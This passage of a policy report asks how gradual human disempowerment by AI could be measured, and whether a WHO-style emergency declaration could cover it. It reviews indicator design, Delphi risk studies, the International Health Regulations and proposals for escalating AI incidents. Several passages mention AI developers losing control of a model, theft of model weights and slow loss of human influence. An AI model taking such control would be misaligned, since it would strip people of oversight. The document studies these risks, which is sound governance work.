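- Arithmetic mean: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.63
- Geometric mean: the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.43
- Minimum: 0.1

A second country scores 0.6 on all three indicators, so it gets 0.6 under every rule. The first country ranks above it under the arithmetic mean and below it under the other two rules. With a threshold of 0.5, the first country would pass under the arithmetic mean and fail under the other two.

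The choice depends on whether strength in one area should be able to make up for weakness in another. With an arithmetic mean, it can do so fully. The first country could raise its result to 0.7 by bringing its two good scores up to the maximum, and would still have almost nobody who could take over from the software. A geometric mean allows some compensation, but offsetting a low score takes much larger gains elsewhere. The UN Development Programme switched the HDI to a geometric mean in 2010, partly for this reason.

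To take back a function, people need to notice that something is wrong, have staff who can do the work, and be free to drop the supplier. Lacking any one of these would stop them, so the lowest score is the best single measure of reversibility. But it depends entirely on one indicator, which may be the least reliable. Acting on the lowest of ten scores is also how 77 states ended up on the list by accident. A body that wanted a single score would do well to use the minimum to choose where to inspect, and to publish every separate score beside it.

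### Expert judgement in place of missing data

For many indicators, most countries have no data to combine. A Delphi study could fill part of the gap. In it, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Anonymity keeps famous or powerful participants from swaying the rest. Kim and colleagues recommend the method for choosing the indicators in their index, because a charity's representative might not openly contradict a large technology company.

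*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

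One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, defined to include people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce human control and may leave people feeling disempowered or mentally enfeebled. It was among the best-covered risks, with 127 experts claiming relevant knowledge. Even with pragmatic efforts, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 5% for every risk, and it exceeded 10% for only five. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

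The experts' comments suggest this average combines estimates of different things. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment by name. Another assigned 10% to severe harm, the level below catastrophe, because people who rely on chatbots for emotional support might kill themselves. A third chose the risk as a top concern because society would come to depend on millions of AI agents and could not simply turn them off. Parts of gradual disempowerment also appear under other headings, such as power centralisation, which the panel gave an 18% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Adding the figures would count some futures twice.

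The scale was also poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. It defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harms such as the global collapse of democracy. None of the ten types of harm was loss of influence itself, so a rich country whose people no longer decided much might score low on most of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts could probably picture these thresholds more easily for security risks than for gradual social change. The five-year horizon also excluded harms that would take longer to develop.

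The dollar threshold shows that wording can affect whether a threshold counts as met. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year. One expert then wrote that AI-assisted fraud already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. The threshold would have been much harder to reach if it were read as the damage from a single event. Any threshold for human influence would also need to state the period it covers.

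Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and write that it is "not an objective threshold". But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study team's summary page, calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The study cites American dam-safety guidelines in support. The Bureau of Reclamation, one of the agencies responsible, considers action increasingly justified as a dam's chance of failure rises above about 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times as high. Dam engineers can check their estimates against a long record of failures, but the Delphi figures are a panel's judgments. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some experts nominated themselves and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than skilled forecasters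 do.

A review body could ask experts narrower questions, such as what share of a ministry's visa refusals officials would reverse if they read the whole file. It could include some ministries for which it already knew the answer and give more weight to the experts whose answers there were close, as the risk analyst Roger Cooke has long recommended. Even so, expert estimates are risky as evidence of a trend. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that countable signs of democracy, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline over a decade in which expert ratings showed a clear one. The experts may have noticed something the counts missed, or they may have been reacting to gloomy news. If the body labelled its expert estimates, readers could at least see which trends relied on them.

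### Gaming an indicator that has consequences

If crossing a threshold brings a penalty or press coverage, people have a reason to avoid crossing it. In the early 2000s the British government wanted ambulances in England to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that some services had recorded many arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside, which suggested that staff had altered the times. A reviewer could look for the same pattern. For example, if the review body counted any file that an official approved in under five minutes as unreviewed, a cluster of approvals at just over five minutes would be a warning sign.

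People who compile an index can also come under pressure. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after a law firm it had hired examined irregularities in the data. The firm concluded that staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had made changes that kept China in 78th place in one edition instead of 85th. A sharp cut-off or a published rank gives people a reason to press for such small changes. Publishing the data and the method would let outsiders repeat the calculation.

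Accurate figures can also miss a shift of decisions to AI. If the body counted only individual benefits decisions, a ministry could return those to officials and let AI write the eligibility rules that the officials apply. Changing the indicators periodically would make this harder, but each change would break the series and require a new baseline. It is probably better to keep the indicators fixed and announce them in advance, but choose at random which offices, weeks and case files to check.

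### Whether outsiders can define empowerment

A more basic objection is that no international body should decide what having influence means. The economist Naila Kabeer argued in 1999 that measures of women's empowerment can reflect outsiders' views of which choices matter, and measures of AI disempowerment could do the same. Suppose officials in one district used to demand bribes for building permits, and software now grants the permits automatically. AI's share of these decisions has risen from zero to 100%, and residents can build without paying bribes. In a neighbouring district, the same software has ended the village meetings that used to decide on permits. The decision share alone would not distinguish the two districts.

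Local measures would describe both districts better, but nobody could compare the results, and a government could choose a definition it was sure to meet. The objection to common measures is strongest when indicators are combined, because weights express a view of what matters. It is weaker for plain facts, such as whether a resident can get a refusal reversed and how long that takes. A body could collect those facts the same way everywhere and let each country's residents say, through surveys or public hearings, which functions they most want to keep in human hands.

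Survey researchers have a partial remedy for differences in what people mean by influence. Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. The researchers also asked everyone to rate imaginary people who had more or less say in solving a local problem, such as a lack of clean water. When they used these ratings to put both countries' answers on a common scale, the Mexicans ranked higher.

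### When states have reason to under-report

Governments might hide how much they have delegated to AI, to avoid embarrassment or protect a competitive advantage. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. Satellite images can't show whether an official or an AI decides a visa application, so a review body would have to check official figures against records that the ministry concerned doesn't control. These could include suppliers' invoices and usage logs, procurement notices, court appeals, confidential interviews with staff, and test applications that the body submits with the government's general consent. Suppliers might refuse to release logs without a legal duty, and interviews could endanger staff in some countries, so the body would have the least evidence about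 the states that most need checking. If the body fills a missing value with the average of the other states, a government with bad figures does better by withholding them. The body could instead publish "not reported" as a separate result, and offer states that report candidly something they want, such as help with training assessors.

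## How the WHO declares an international health emergency

The WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) nine times since 2009. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, set criteria for a declaration but no numerical threshold, and they leave the decision to the WHO's Director-General. States last revised the regulations through *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), a resolution of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body.

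### The definition

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an "extraordinary event" that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The number of deaths isn't part of the definition. The WHO never convened a committee to consider the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010, although it killed nearly 10,000 people.

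An event can be an outbreak or anything else that could cause disease, whatever its origin, so a chemical or radiation accident could qualify. The regulations do not define "extraordinary", a word that matters as much for ending an emergency as for declaring one. When the WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, the disease was still killing people in most countries, with about 3,400 known deaths in the previous week, but governments had learned to expect it.

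### What governments must report

Each state must have an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. National authorities should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If they find the event may be a PHEIC, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. Annex 2 of the regulations gives them four questions for assessing the event.

| Question | Examples of grounds for answering yes |
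|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Cases or deaths are high for the place and time; the country needs outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knows the cause; a disease returns after the country had eliminated it |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A patient has recently been abroad; there are linked cases in other states |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions; foreign officials or journalists have asked about it |

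A government must notify the WHO if at least two of the answers are yes. The rule is deliberately easy to trigger, and 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers meet it. Suppose 14 people in a port city catch a fever that doctors cannot identify, and all of them recover. The impact is not serious, but the event is unusual, so the government must report it if one of the patients flew home from abroad the week before. Even without the flight, a few calls from foreign journalists could lead to a second yes.

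States must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or any new subtype of human influenza, and they can skip the annex's questions. The annex does not make these diseases automatic emergencies, although people sometimes describe them that way.

Governments have reasons to keep quiet about outbreaks, which can reduce trade and tourism. The WHO may therefore use reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them, and the state must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses the WHO's offer of help, the WHO can pass what it knows to other countries. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows a small change to this rule, from "may share" to "should share" when the size of the risk justifies it.

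### Who decides

If the Director-General thinks that a PHEIC is occurring, he consults the state concerned. If they agree that it is, he asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he also asks the committee whether there is an emergency.

The Director-General selects the committee for each event from a standing roster of experts, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The affected state may present its case to the committee but may not delay the meeting to do so. The Director-General makes the final decision after receiving the committee's advice. In 2009 and 2010 the WHO kept the members' names secret while the committee was advising on swine flu. The WHO now has to send all states the committee's membership and views, along with the evidence for the WHO's recommendations.

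Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected state
- the four questions in Annex 2
- the Emergency Committee's advice
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

The article gives none of these a weight. It also leaves some doubt about whether the committee must meet before the Director-General decides. This became important in May 2026, when Ebola caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, determined on 17 May that the outbreak was a PHEIC, after consulting the two governments. The committee had not yet met. The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed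 IHR Procedures* quotes him telling the World Health Assembly that no Director-General had declared a PHEIC before the committee met. Health authorities had by then confirmed only 32 cases but suspected more than 500.

Tedros could point to the rule that he consults the committee about recommendations once he and the affected states agree. A critic could reply that the committee's advice is among the things he must consider, which he cannot do before the committee has given it. When the committee met, it rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally, according to Health Policy Watch.

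### Temporary recommendations and the end of an emergency

Once the Director-General declares a PHEIC, they must issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding. The regulations list options ranging from no specific measures, through vaccination checks and contact tracing, to refusing entry to travellers. A state may impose stricter measures than the WHO advises, but it must give the WHO its reasons if those measures significantly interfere with international traffic, for instance by delaying travellers for more than 24 hours.

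Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. In the 2026 Ebola emergency, the committee's advice led to a first set in May, published in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out separate advice for states at different levels of risk.

The recommendations must also end no later than the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. On a plain reading, those for polio should have lapsed in May 2015 and those for COVID-19 in May 2021, but the WHO kept issuing both. The declaration itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General ends it.

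To end a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected states and the committee again and weighs the same factors, except for the four questions in Annex 2, which are mainly useful for identifying new events. The 2024 amendments add that an emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition. If a risk remains, the WHO can switch to standing recommendations, which are also non-binding but suit routine or periodic use, as it did for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox.

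### The pandemic emergency and the alert that states left out

The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding those states' health systems' capacity to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
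3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. A few states that had refused an earlier change to the timetable had another year. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, as did Italy and some other states. The older text, which provides for a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, still applies to states that rejected them.

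The Bundibugyo outbreak was the first new event for which the Director-General had to consider both levels, and he found that it did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. Under the regulations, both levels lead to the same kinds of recommendation, so the higher one changes little. It is meant to matter more under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025. Under a planned scheme, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. The treaty could not open for signature until states had agreed an annex on how to share pathogens.

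In January 2020 the committee on COVID-19 complained that its only options were to declare an emergency or not, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate alert. States later proposed several versions, and the draft amendments for a time included an "early action alert", but negotiators dropped it. The adopted Article 12 has only the PHEIC and the pandemic emergency, the higher of the two.

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention can declare a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security, a regional designation outside the regulations, and did so for the Bundibugyo outbreak. According to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*, the agency's advisers recommended in September that it keep the designation while monitoring progress against clearly defined criteria for stepping down. The WHO's definition of a PHEIC includes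 no such criteria.

### Nine declarations

| Event | Declared | Ended | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 (swine) influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 16 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | More than 150 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 20 |
| Zika and clusters of microcephaly | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 10 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
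| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox, worldwide | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 10 |
| Mpox, mainly in Africa | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 13 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) in Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | 6 so far |

Seven of the nine declarations have ended, after 10 to 39 months. The newest seems unlikely to end soon. When the committee held its second meeting in August, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, but the WHO reported that members regarded the Ebola epidemic's rapid growth in Congo as a "grave concern". By mid-November there had been more than 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, with 400 to 500 new infections a week, and Tedros kept the declaration in force, according to Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026). The WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on 27 November.

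The WHO chose not to declare an emergency over Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that emerged in Saudi Arabia and reached more than 20 countries. A committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 to discuss it and never advised a declaration, partly because most transmission happened in hospitals and did not continue in the wider community.

### Polio: an emergency for more than twelve years

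The WHO declared the spread of wild polio an international emergency in 2014, although the virus caused only 359 known cases of paralysis worldwide that year. The WHO had spent decades trying to eradicate the disease, and the virus was returning to countries that had eliminated it. In the first months of 2014 it had spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. The WHO's emergency committee feared that the eradication campaign would fail if this continued.

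The WHO advised states that were exporting the virus to declare a national emergency and to make sure that residents had a recent vaccine dose, and a certificate to prove it, before travelling abroad. Known wild cases fell to 6 in 2021 but rose to 99 in 2024, all of them in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Strains descended from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine also continued to cause outbreaks elsewhere.

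The committee has met more than 40 times, roughly every three months. Its members have discussed whether an emergency can sensibly last this long, and standing recommendations would be an obvious alternative. The argument for keeping the declaration is that ending it might suggest that polio no longer matters, just when the last cases are the hardest to prevent. But a declaration that has been in force for more than a decade gives health ministers no new information. The polio case also shows that the procedure can accommodate a slow problem, provided that everyone agrees on the goal, which for polio is unusually clear because it is zero cases.

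### COVID-19: an alarm that many states ignored

The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were divided, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. He declared one on 30 January, when the WHO had counted 7,818 cases, fewer than 100 of them outside China.

A PHEIC was then the highest alarm available. Yet the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that most countries had waited to see what would happen and that February 2020 was a lost month. Other countries immediately restricted travel from China, against the WHO's advice. On 11 March, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the regulations, but many governments introduced their strictest measures in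 the following two weeks.

Italy had locked down the whole country before Tedros used the word "pandemic", and other governments could see hospitals in northern Italy filling up. They may have been reacting to that, so the timing does not prove that the word prompted them to act. The belief that it did helped persuade states to add "pandemic emergency" to the regulations. If governments were reacting to the hospitals, the new legal label will not do much in the next outbreak during the weeks when there is little to see.

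### Mpox: a Director-General against most of his committee

In June 2022 the committee on mpox advised against a declaration. It met again on 21 July, when the WHO had counted 14,533 cases in 72 countries. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

He explained the decision by going through the five factors in Article 12. Countries' reports showed that the virus had spread rapidly to places that had not had it before, and in his view the event met the criteria for a PHEIC. The committee had not reached a consensus. The scientific evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns. He rated the risk as moderate worldwide but high in Europe.

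Opponents noted that the disease was rarely severe, that cases were concentrated in about a dozen countries, and that most patients were men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters thought that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition and that acting early would give the best chance of stopping transmission. The two sides had nearly the same facts but disagreed about whether members should apply the definition alone or also consider whether a declaration would help.

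### How consistently committees applied the criteria

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, from swine flu to the early months of COVID-19. For each, they noted which parts of the definition the committee had relied on and how it explained its advice. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an event had met. They recommended standard guidance on what each criterion means. They relied on published summaries, so some committees may have reasoned more carefully than those summaries show.

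The Ebola outbreak of 2018–20 in eastern Congo is the clearest example. The committee advised against a declaration three times. In April 2019 it said that declaring a PHEIC at that stage had no added benefit, although benefit is not part of the definition. Eccleston-Turner and Kamradt-Scott (2019), in *Transparency in IHR emergency committee decision making*, compared this with 13 earlier refusals, in which committees wrote that an event did not meet the conditions. By the committee's third meeting, in June, the outbreak had killed about 1,400 people and spread to Uganda, but the committee still judged that it did not meet all the criteria. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a Congolese city with an international airport.

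Some of this has an innocent explanation. Congo's economy was fragile, its neighbours might have closed their borders, and international teams were already working there, so the committee could reasonably argue that a declaration would do more harm than good. But the regulations let it make that argument only through its reading of the criteria, which made the criteria look more flexible than they are.

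*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compared H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika, and found that the WHO did not declare emergencies faster for more severe outbreaks. It declared the West African Ebola emergency more than four months after officials confirmed the disease in Guinea. Hoffman and Silverberg suggested that the international response speeds up when Americans fall ill, but three outbreaks are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in countries' ability to test for the disease.

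### The all-or-nothing criticism

Critics argue that committees wait too long because they can only advise for or against declaring an emergency. A declaration can damage the affected country's trade, so members want to be sure before advising one, and by then the early weeks have passed. A lower alert level would let the WHO warn governments sooner, on weaker evidence and with less economic harm.

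One objection to grades is that the WHO has tried them before. In 2009 it used a six-phase scale for influenza and raised it to the top phase in June for a virus that caused mild illness in most people. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, but the public took them to measure how dangerous it was. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and it replaced the scale in 2013. A committee that would otherwise have declared an emergency might also choose a lower level because it is more comfortable.

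Defenders can add that the declaration is less binary than it looks. The committee rated the risk of the Bundibugyo outbreak separately for the country, the region and the world, and the August recommendations gave different groups of states different advice. Committees have also published advice after deciding against a PHEIC. In the COVID-19 case, a lower-level alert on 23 January might have gained a week, but most governments then ignored the PHEIC for a month.

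### What the procedure relies on

A laboratory test can usually determine whether a person has Ebola, so case counts from different countries are roughly comparable, though never complete. In September, according to allAfrica, about 60% of the reported deaths in the Bundibugyo outbreak were still happening outside treatment centres, where patients may have infected people whom nobody was tracing. When a disease has no simple test, the count depends on how a case is defined. In December 2015 Brazil lowered the head circumference at which a newborn counted as a suspected case of microcephaly from 33 to 32 centimetres, so many babies no longer counted as suspected cases.

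The procedure also depends on an event having a location, because the state where it occurs has a role at nearly every step, from the first report and the consultation to nominating an expert and proposing an end to the emergency. By November 2026 the WHO (2026) could locate the Ebola cases in 67 health zones across eight Congolese provinces. COVID-19 eventually occurred in nearly every state, so consulting the affected countries became much the same as consulting every country.

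Dates matter because the rules set deadlines of 24 hours, 48 hours and three months. These start when an official assesses or declares something, so nobody has to know when the outbreak began. But something must make the situation look different from the day before, such as a positive test or a cluster of patients in one ward.

Governments also have to know roughly what to do. In May 2026 there was no approved vaccine against the Bundibugyo virus, but health workers already knew how to isolate patients and trace their contacts. Zika was a partial exception, because in early 2016 nobody had established that the virus caused microcephaly. The committee advised a declaration largely because of that uncertainty, and much of its advice concerned surveillance and research. Although the virus was still circulating that November, the WHO ended the emergency once researchers had confirmed the link,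 and moved the work to a long-term programme.

The end of an emergency is easiest to identify for Ebola. The WHO considers an outbreak over if no new cases appear for 42 days after the last patient has recovered or been buried, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. For polio, the end would be eradication. COVID-19 had no such marker, and Tedros decided the emergency was over only after 15 committee meetings.

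## Testing the indicators against emergency criteria

Even polio, the longest-running of the nine emergencies, involves a known virus and a list of affected countries. Doctors and lawyers have asked the WHO to declare a PHEIC for two harms that build up over decades, antimicrobial resistance and climate change. In both cases the argument was about whether a trend can be an "extraordinary event", which is also the main difficulty for gradual disempowerment.

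### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. *A Call for Action* (Wernli, Haustein and colleagues, 2011) proposed using the International Health Regulations against it. Its example was a group of gut bacteria that had become resistant to carbapenems, antibiotics that often still worked when others failed. Since 2007 one such strain had spread from Greece to at least nine other European countries, often in patients moving between hospitals. In Hungary, a single patient from a Greek hospital led to six more cases.

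Wernli and colleagues applied the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations to a new, untreatable bacterial strain. They concluded that the answer would be yes to at least two, those on serious impact and international spread. They also gave the counter-arguments that most of the harm fell on people already in hospital, that resistance is an expected result of using antibiotics, and that it spreads slowly compared with flu. They expected very few declarations. They mainly wanted governments to notify the WHO, which could then warn other countries to screen patients arriving from affected hospitals.

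In *A Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, a reply in the same journal, Kamradt-Scott (2011) wrote that resistance had appeared regularly since the 1940s, so its global spread was hardly extraordinary. He took the word "emergency" to imply immediacy. He also worried about the volume of reports. In the late 1990s the WHO had tried a system in which countries reported groups of symptoms, but abandoned it early, largely because it produced too many reports.

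The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Kamradt-Scott objected to reporting every resistant infection, which Wernli and colleagues had not proposed, and he accepted that outbreaks of these bacteria might warrant a report. The case for using the regulations was stronger for a new strain in a particular hospital than for resistance as a whole.

In a survey of the national offices that handle notifications, only just over half thought that a fatal hospital outbreak of an untreatable strain was notifiable. Governments also had reasons not to report resistance. The Indian government reacted fiercely to claims that a resistant strain found in Britain had come from India, and Wernli and colleagues suggested that income from medical tourism could discourage reporting. The WHO has never declared an emergency over resistance. In 2024 governments instead adopted a political declaration at the UN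 General Assembly that aims to cut deaths linked to resistance by 10% by 2030.

### Climate change

In March 2020, Harmer, Eder and colleagues, in *WHO should declare climate change a public health emergency*, called climate change a "totalising event" that would kill more people than all previous PHEICs combined. The definition of a PHEIC doesn't mention the number of deaths, so this comparison could not show that climate change qualifies. Their better argument was that climate change fits the regulations' definition of an event, which includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Warming allows the mosquitoes that carry dengue to live in new places, and this century it could expose nearly a billion more people to the viruses they carry. Harmer and colleagues conceded that "event" implies something discrete and time-bound, and wanted states to widen the definition. In a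 2022 report, Public Policy Projects, a British policy institute, asked the WHO to widen it too, according to the UK Health Alliance on Climate Change (2022).

In October 2023, editors of more than 200 medical journals published *Time to treat the climate and nature crisis*, an editorial that asked for a declaration no later than the World Health Assembly of May 2024. They read the regulations as requiring something "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected". They accepted that the crisis was neither sudden nor unexpected, but thought it qualified because it was serious and unusual.

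In a legal analysis in *Planetary Health*, Phelan (2024) was sympathetic to the editors' aim but pointed out that they had confused the definition of a PHEIC with the questions governments answer when deciding whether to notify the WHO. She described two readings of "event". On the broad reading, climate change is itself an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. On the narrow reading, only individual outbreaks count, and someone has to show that warming caused or worsened each one, which scientists cannot yet do quickly enough to guide a response. There was no precedent for treating climate change as a PHEIC on either reading, but Phelan thought the Director-General should consider convening a committee.

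Phelan also noted that a declaration would release no money and create no new legal duties, and that its main effect would be non-binding recommendations. She still thought its symbolic importance was hard to overstate. The 2024 Assembly passed a resolution recognising climate change as a major threat to public health, but the Director-General made no declaration.

The latest request came on 17 May 2026, the day Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency. It came from the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health, an independent advisory body convened by the WHO's regional director for Europe. The commission's *Call to Action* argues that the risks of climate change exceed the regulations' criteria because they are extraordinary in scale, cross borders and require a coordinated response. It concedes that climate change is not legally an "event", because it is systemic and has no time limit,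 but still asks for formal recognition. According to the WHO's *Climate change is a health crisis* (2026), the commission believes that the lack of an emergency designation has let governments treat climate change as a chronic background condition.

Robb Butler, who represents the WHO's European office on climate and health, responded the next day in an interview, WHO's *Here we have a catastrophic event* (2026). He agreed that climate change was catastrophic, but said it was "not epidemic and it's not time-bound", so it did not fit the regulations. He thought the commission knew this and was "looking for an alarm bell to press". The article's own text also claims that a declaration would trigger binding obligations on states. That is hard to reconcile with Phelan's analysis, and suggests that some people may support a declaration because they think it has powers it lacks.

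Butler works for a regional office, and the Director-General makes the decision. In June, Karolinska Institutet's *Should climate change be declared a global health emergency?* (2026) reported that the WHO was still discussing the request. At a panel there, some speakers hoped a declaration would increase political commitment. Others feared it would dilute a tool better kept for outbreaks such as Ebola. Most of the audience voted in favour.

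The climate campaigners had much better evidence of harm than anyone has for gradual disempowerment. For example, heat killed an estimated 63,000 people in the European region in 2024. Their request still faced the difficulty that the WHO defines an emergency as an "event", so better indicators alone would not solve the problem for a body that copied this definition. A new body could write its own definition, but it would then have to explain how an emergency differs from a trend.

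### Proposals for an international AI emergency

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists emergency response as one of seven models for an international AI organisation. The proposal that most resembles a PHEIC is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It suggests joint emergency intervention in scenarios of extreme risk, modelled on the WHO's Emergency Committee.

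In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House expects that a crisis could make governments willing to cooperate. It recommends that they draft treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines", and give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond. Its examples are AI-enabled biological weapons, autonomous military systems and financial shocks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), recent rules in the European Union and the United States rely on similar triggers, including capability levels and reports of serious incidents.

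*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. It uses eight criteria to determine whether an incident should be escalated to international coordination, prompt an alert to other countries, or be discarded. Three kinds of incident are escalated at once, even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the main considerations are how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether similar incidents share a cause. In a test on ten real and constructed incidents, five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

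The hypothetical welfare ministry that gradually handed its decisions to software would probably be classed as a discard. AI is a cause of the change, but the case involves no stolen model, severe injury, spread to another country or near miss. Grouping it with similar ministries might not change the result, because the scheme's severity scale fit poorly with harms such as emotional dependence and loss of dignity.

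Gomez and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem: ongoing harms with no clear beginning or end, which they call "standing conditions". Their examples include the risks of disempowerment that *Who's in Charge?* found in conversations with Claude. An alarm designed for events would sound either permanently or never for such a condition. They propose adapting the approach of banks, which accept a normal level of fraud losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common, severe or widespread a harm is. That would catch a sudden jump in delegation, but it might miss a ministry that handed over 2% more of its decisions every year, because the change would be steady.

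None of these proposals includes a trigger for a slow loss of human influence, and neither do the recent calls from Guterres and from about 400 scientists.

### Four families of indicators and six criteria

The table tests each family of indicators against six criteria, using the most recent suitable figure for each family. Three criteria come from the definition of a PHEIC (an extraordinary event, a risk to other states and a possible need for joint action). The other three are things the procedure relies on (a date and place, a known response and a recognisable end).

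| | Economic decisions | Government decisions | Expertise | Supplier dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent figure | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | US agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025; AI's share of decisions is unknown | Employment of young Americans in the most exposed jobs was 19% below their peers' in August 2026 | The top three made up 44% of the model suppliers that British financial firms named in 2024 |
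| Extraordinary event? | Doubtful: the rise was steep, but at one AI company | No: offices adopt systems one at a time | No: skills fade and staff retire over years | Sometimes: a sudden withdrawal may be, a high market share is not |
| Effect across borders? | Possibly, through competition | Rarely: most decisions affect a country's own residents | Rarely: most lost skills affect local services | Yes: a fault in Virginia disrupted a British bank |
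| Need for joint action? | Yes, if countries that keep people in charge keep losing ground | Mostly no: a state can restore its own reviews | Mostly no: a state can train its own staff | Yes: one government may control a supplier that many need |
| Date and place? | Only where firms publish records | A place, but rarely a date | Only if someone tests the staff | Yes for an outage, no for growing reliance |
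| Known response? | No agreed one | Yes, while qualified staff remain | Yes, but training may take years | Yes: another supplier or manual work |
| Condition for ending? | None yet | Officials catch an agreed share of planted errors | Staff can handle the full caseload unaided | People can replace the supplier within an agreed time |

The figures come from different countries, years and kinds of organisation, so nobody can use them to compare one family of indicators with another. A committee with only these figures could not say how much influence people had lost in any country.

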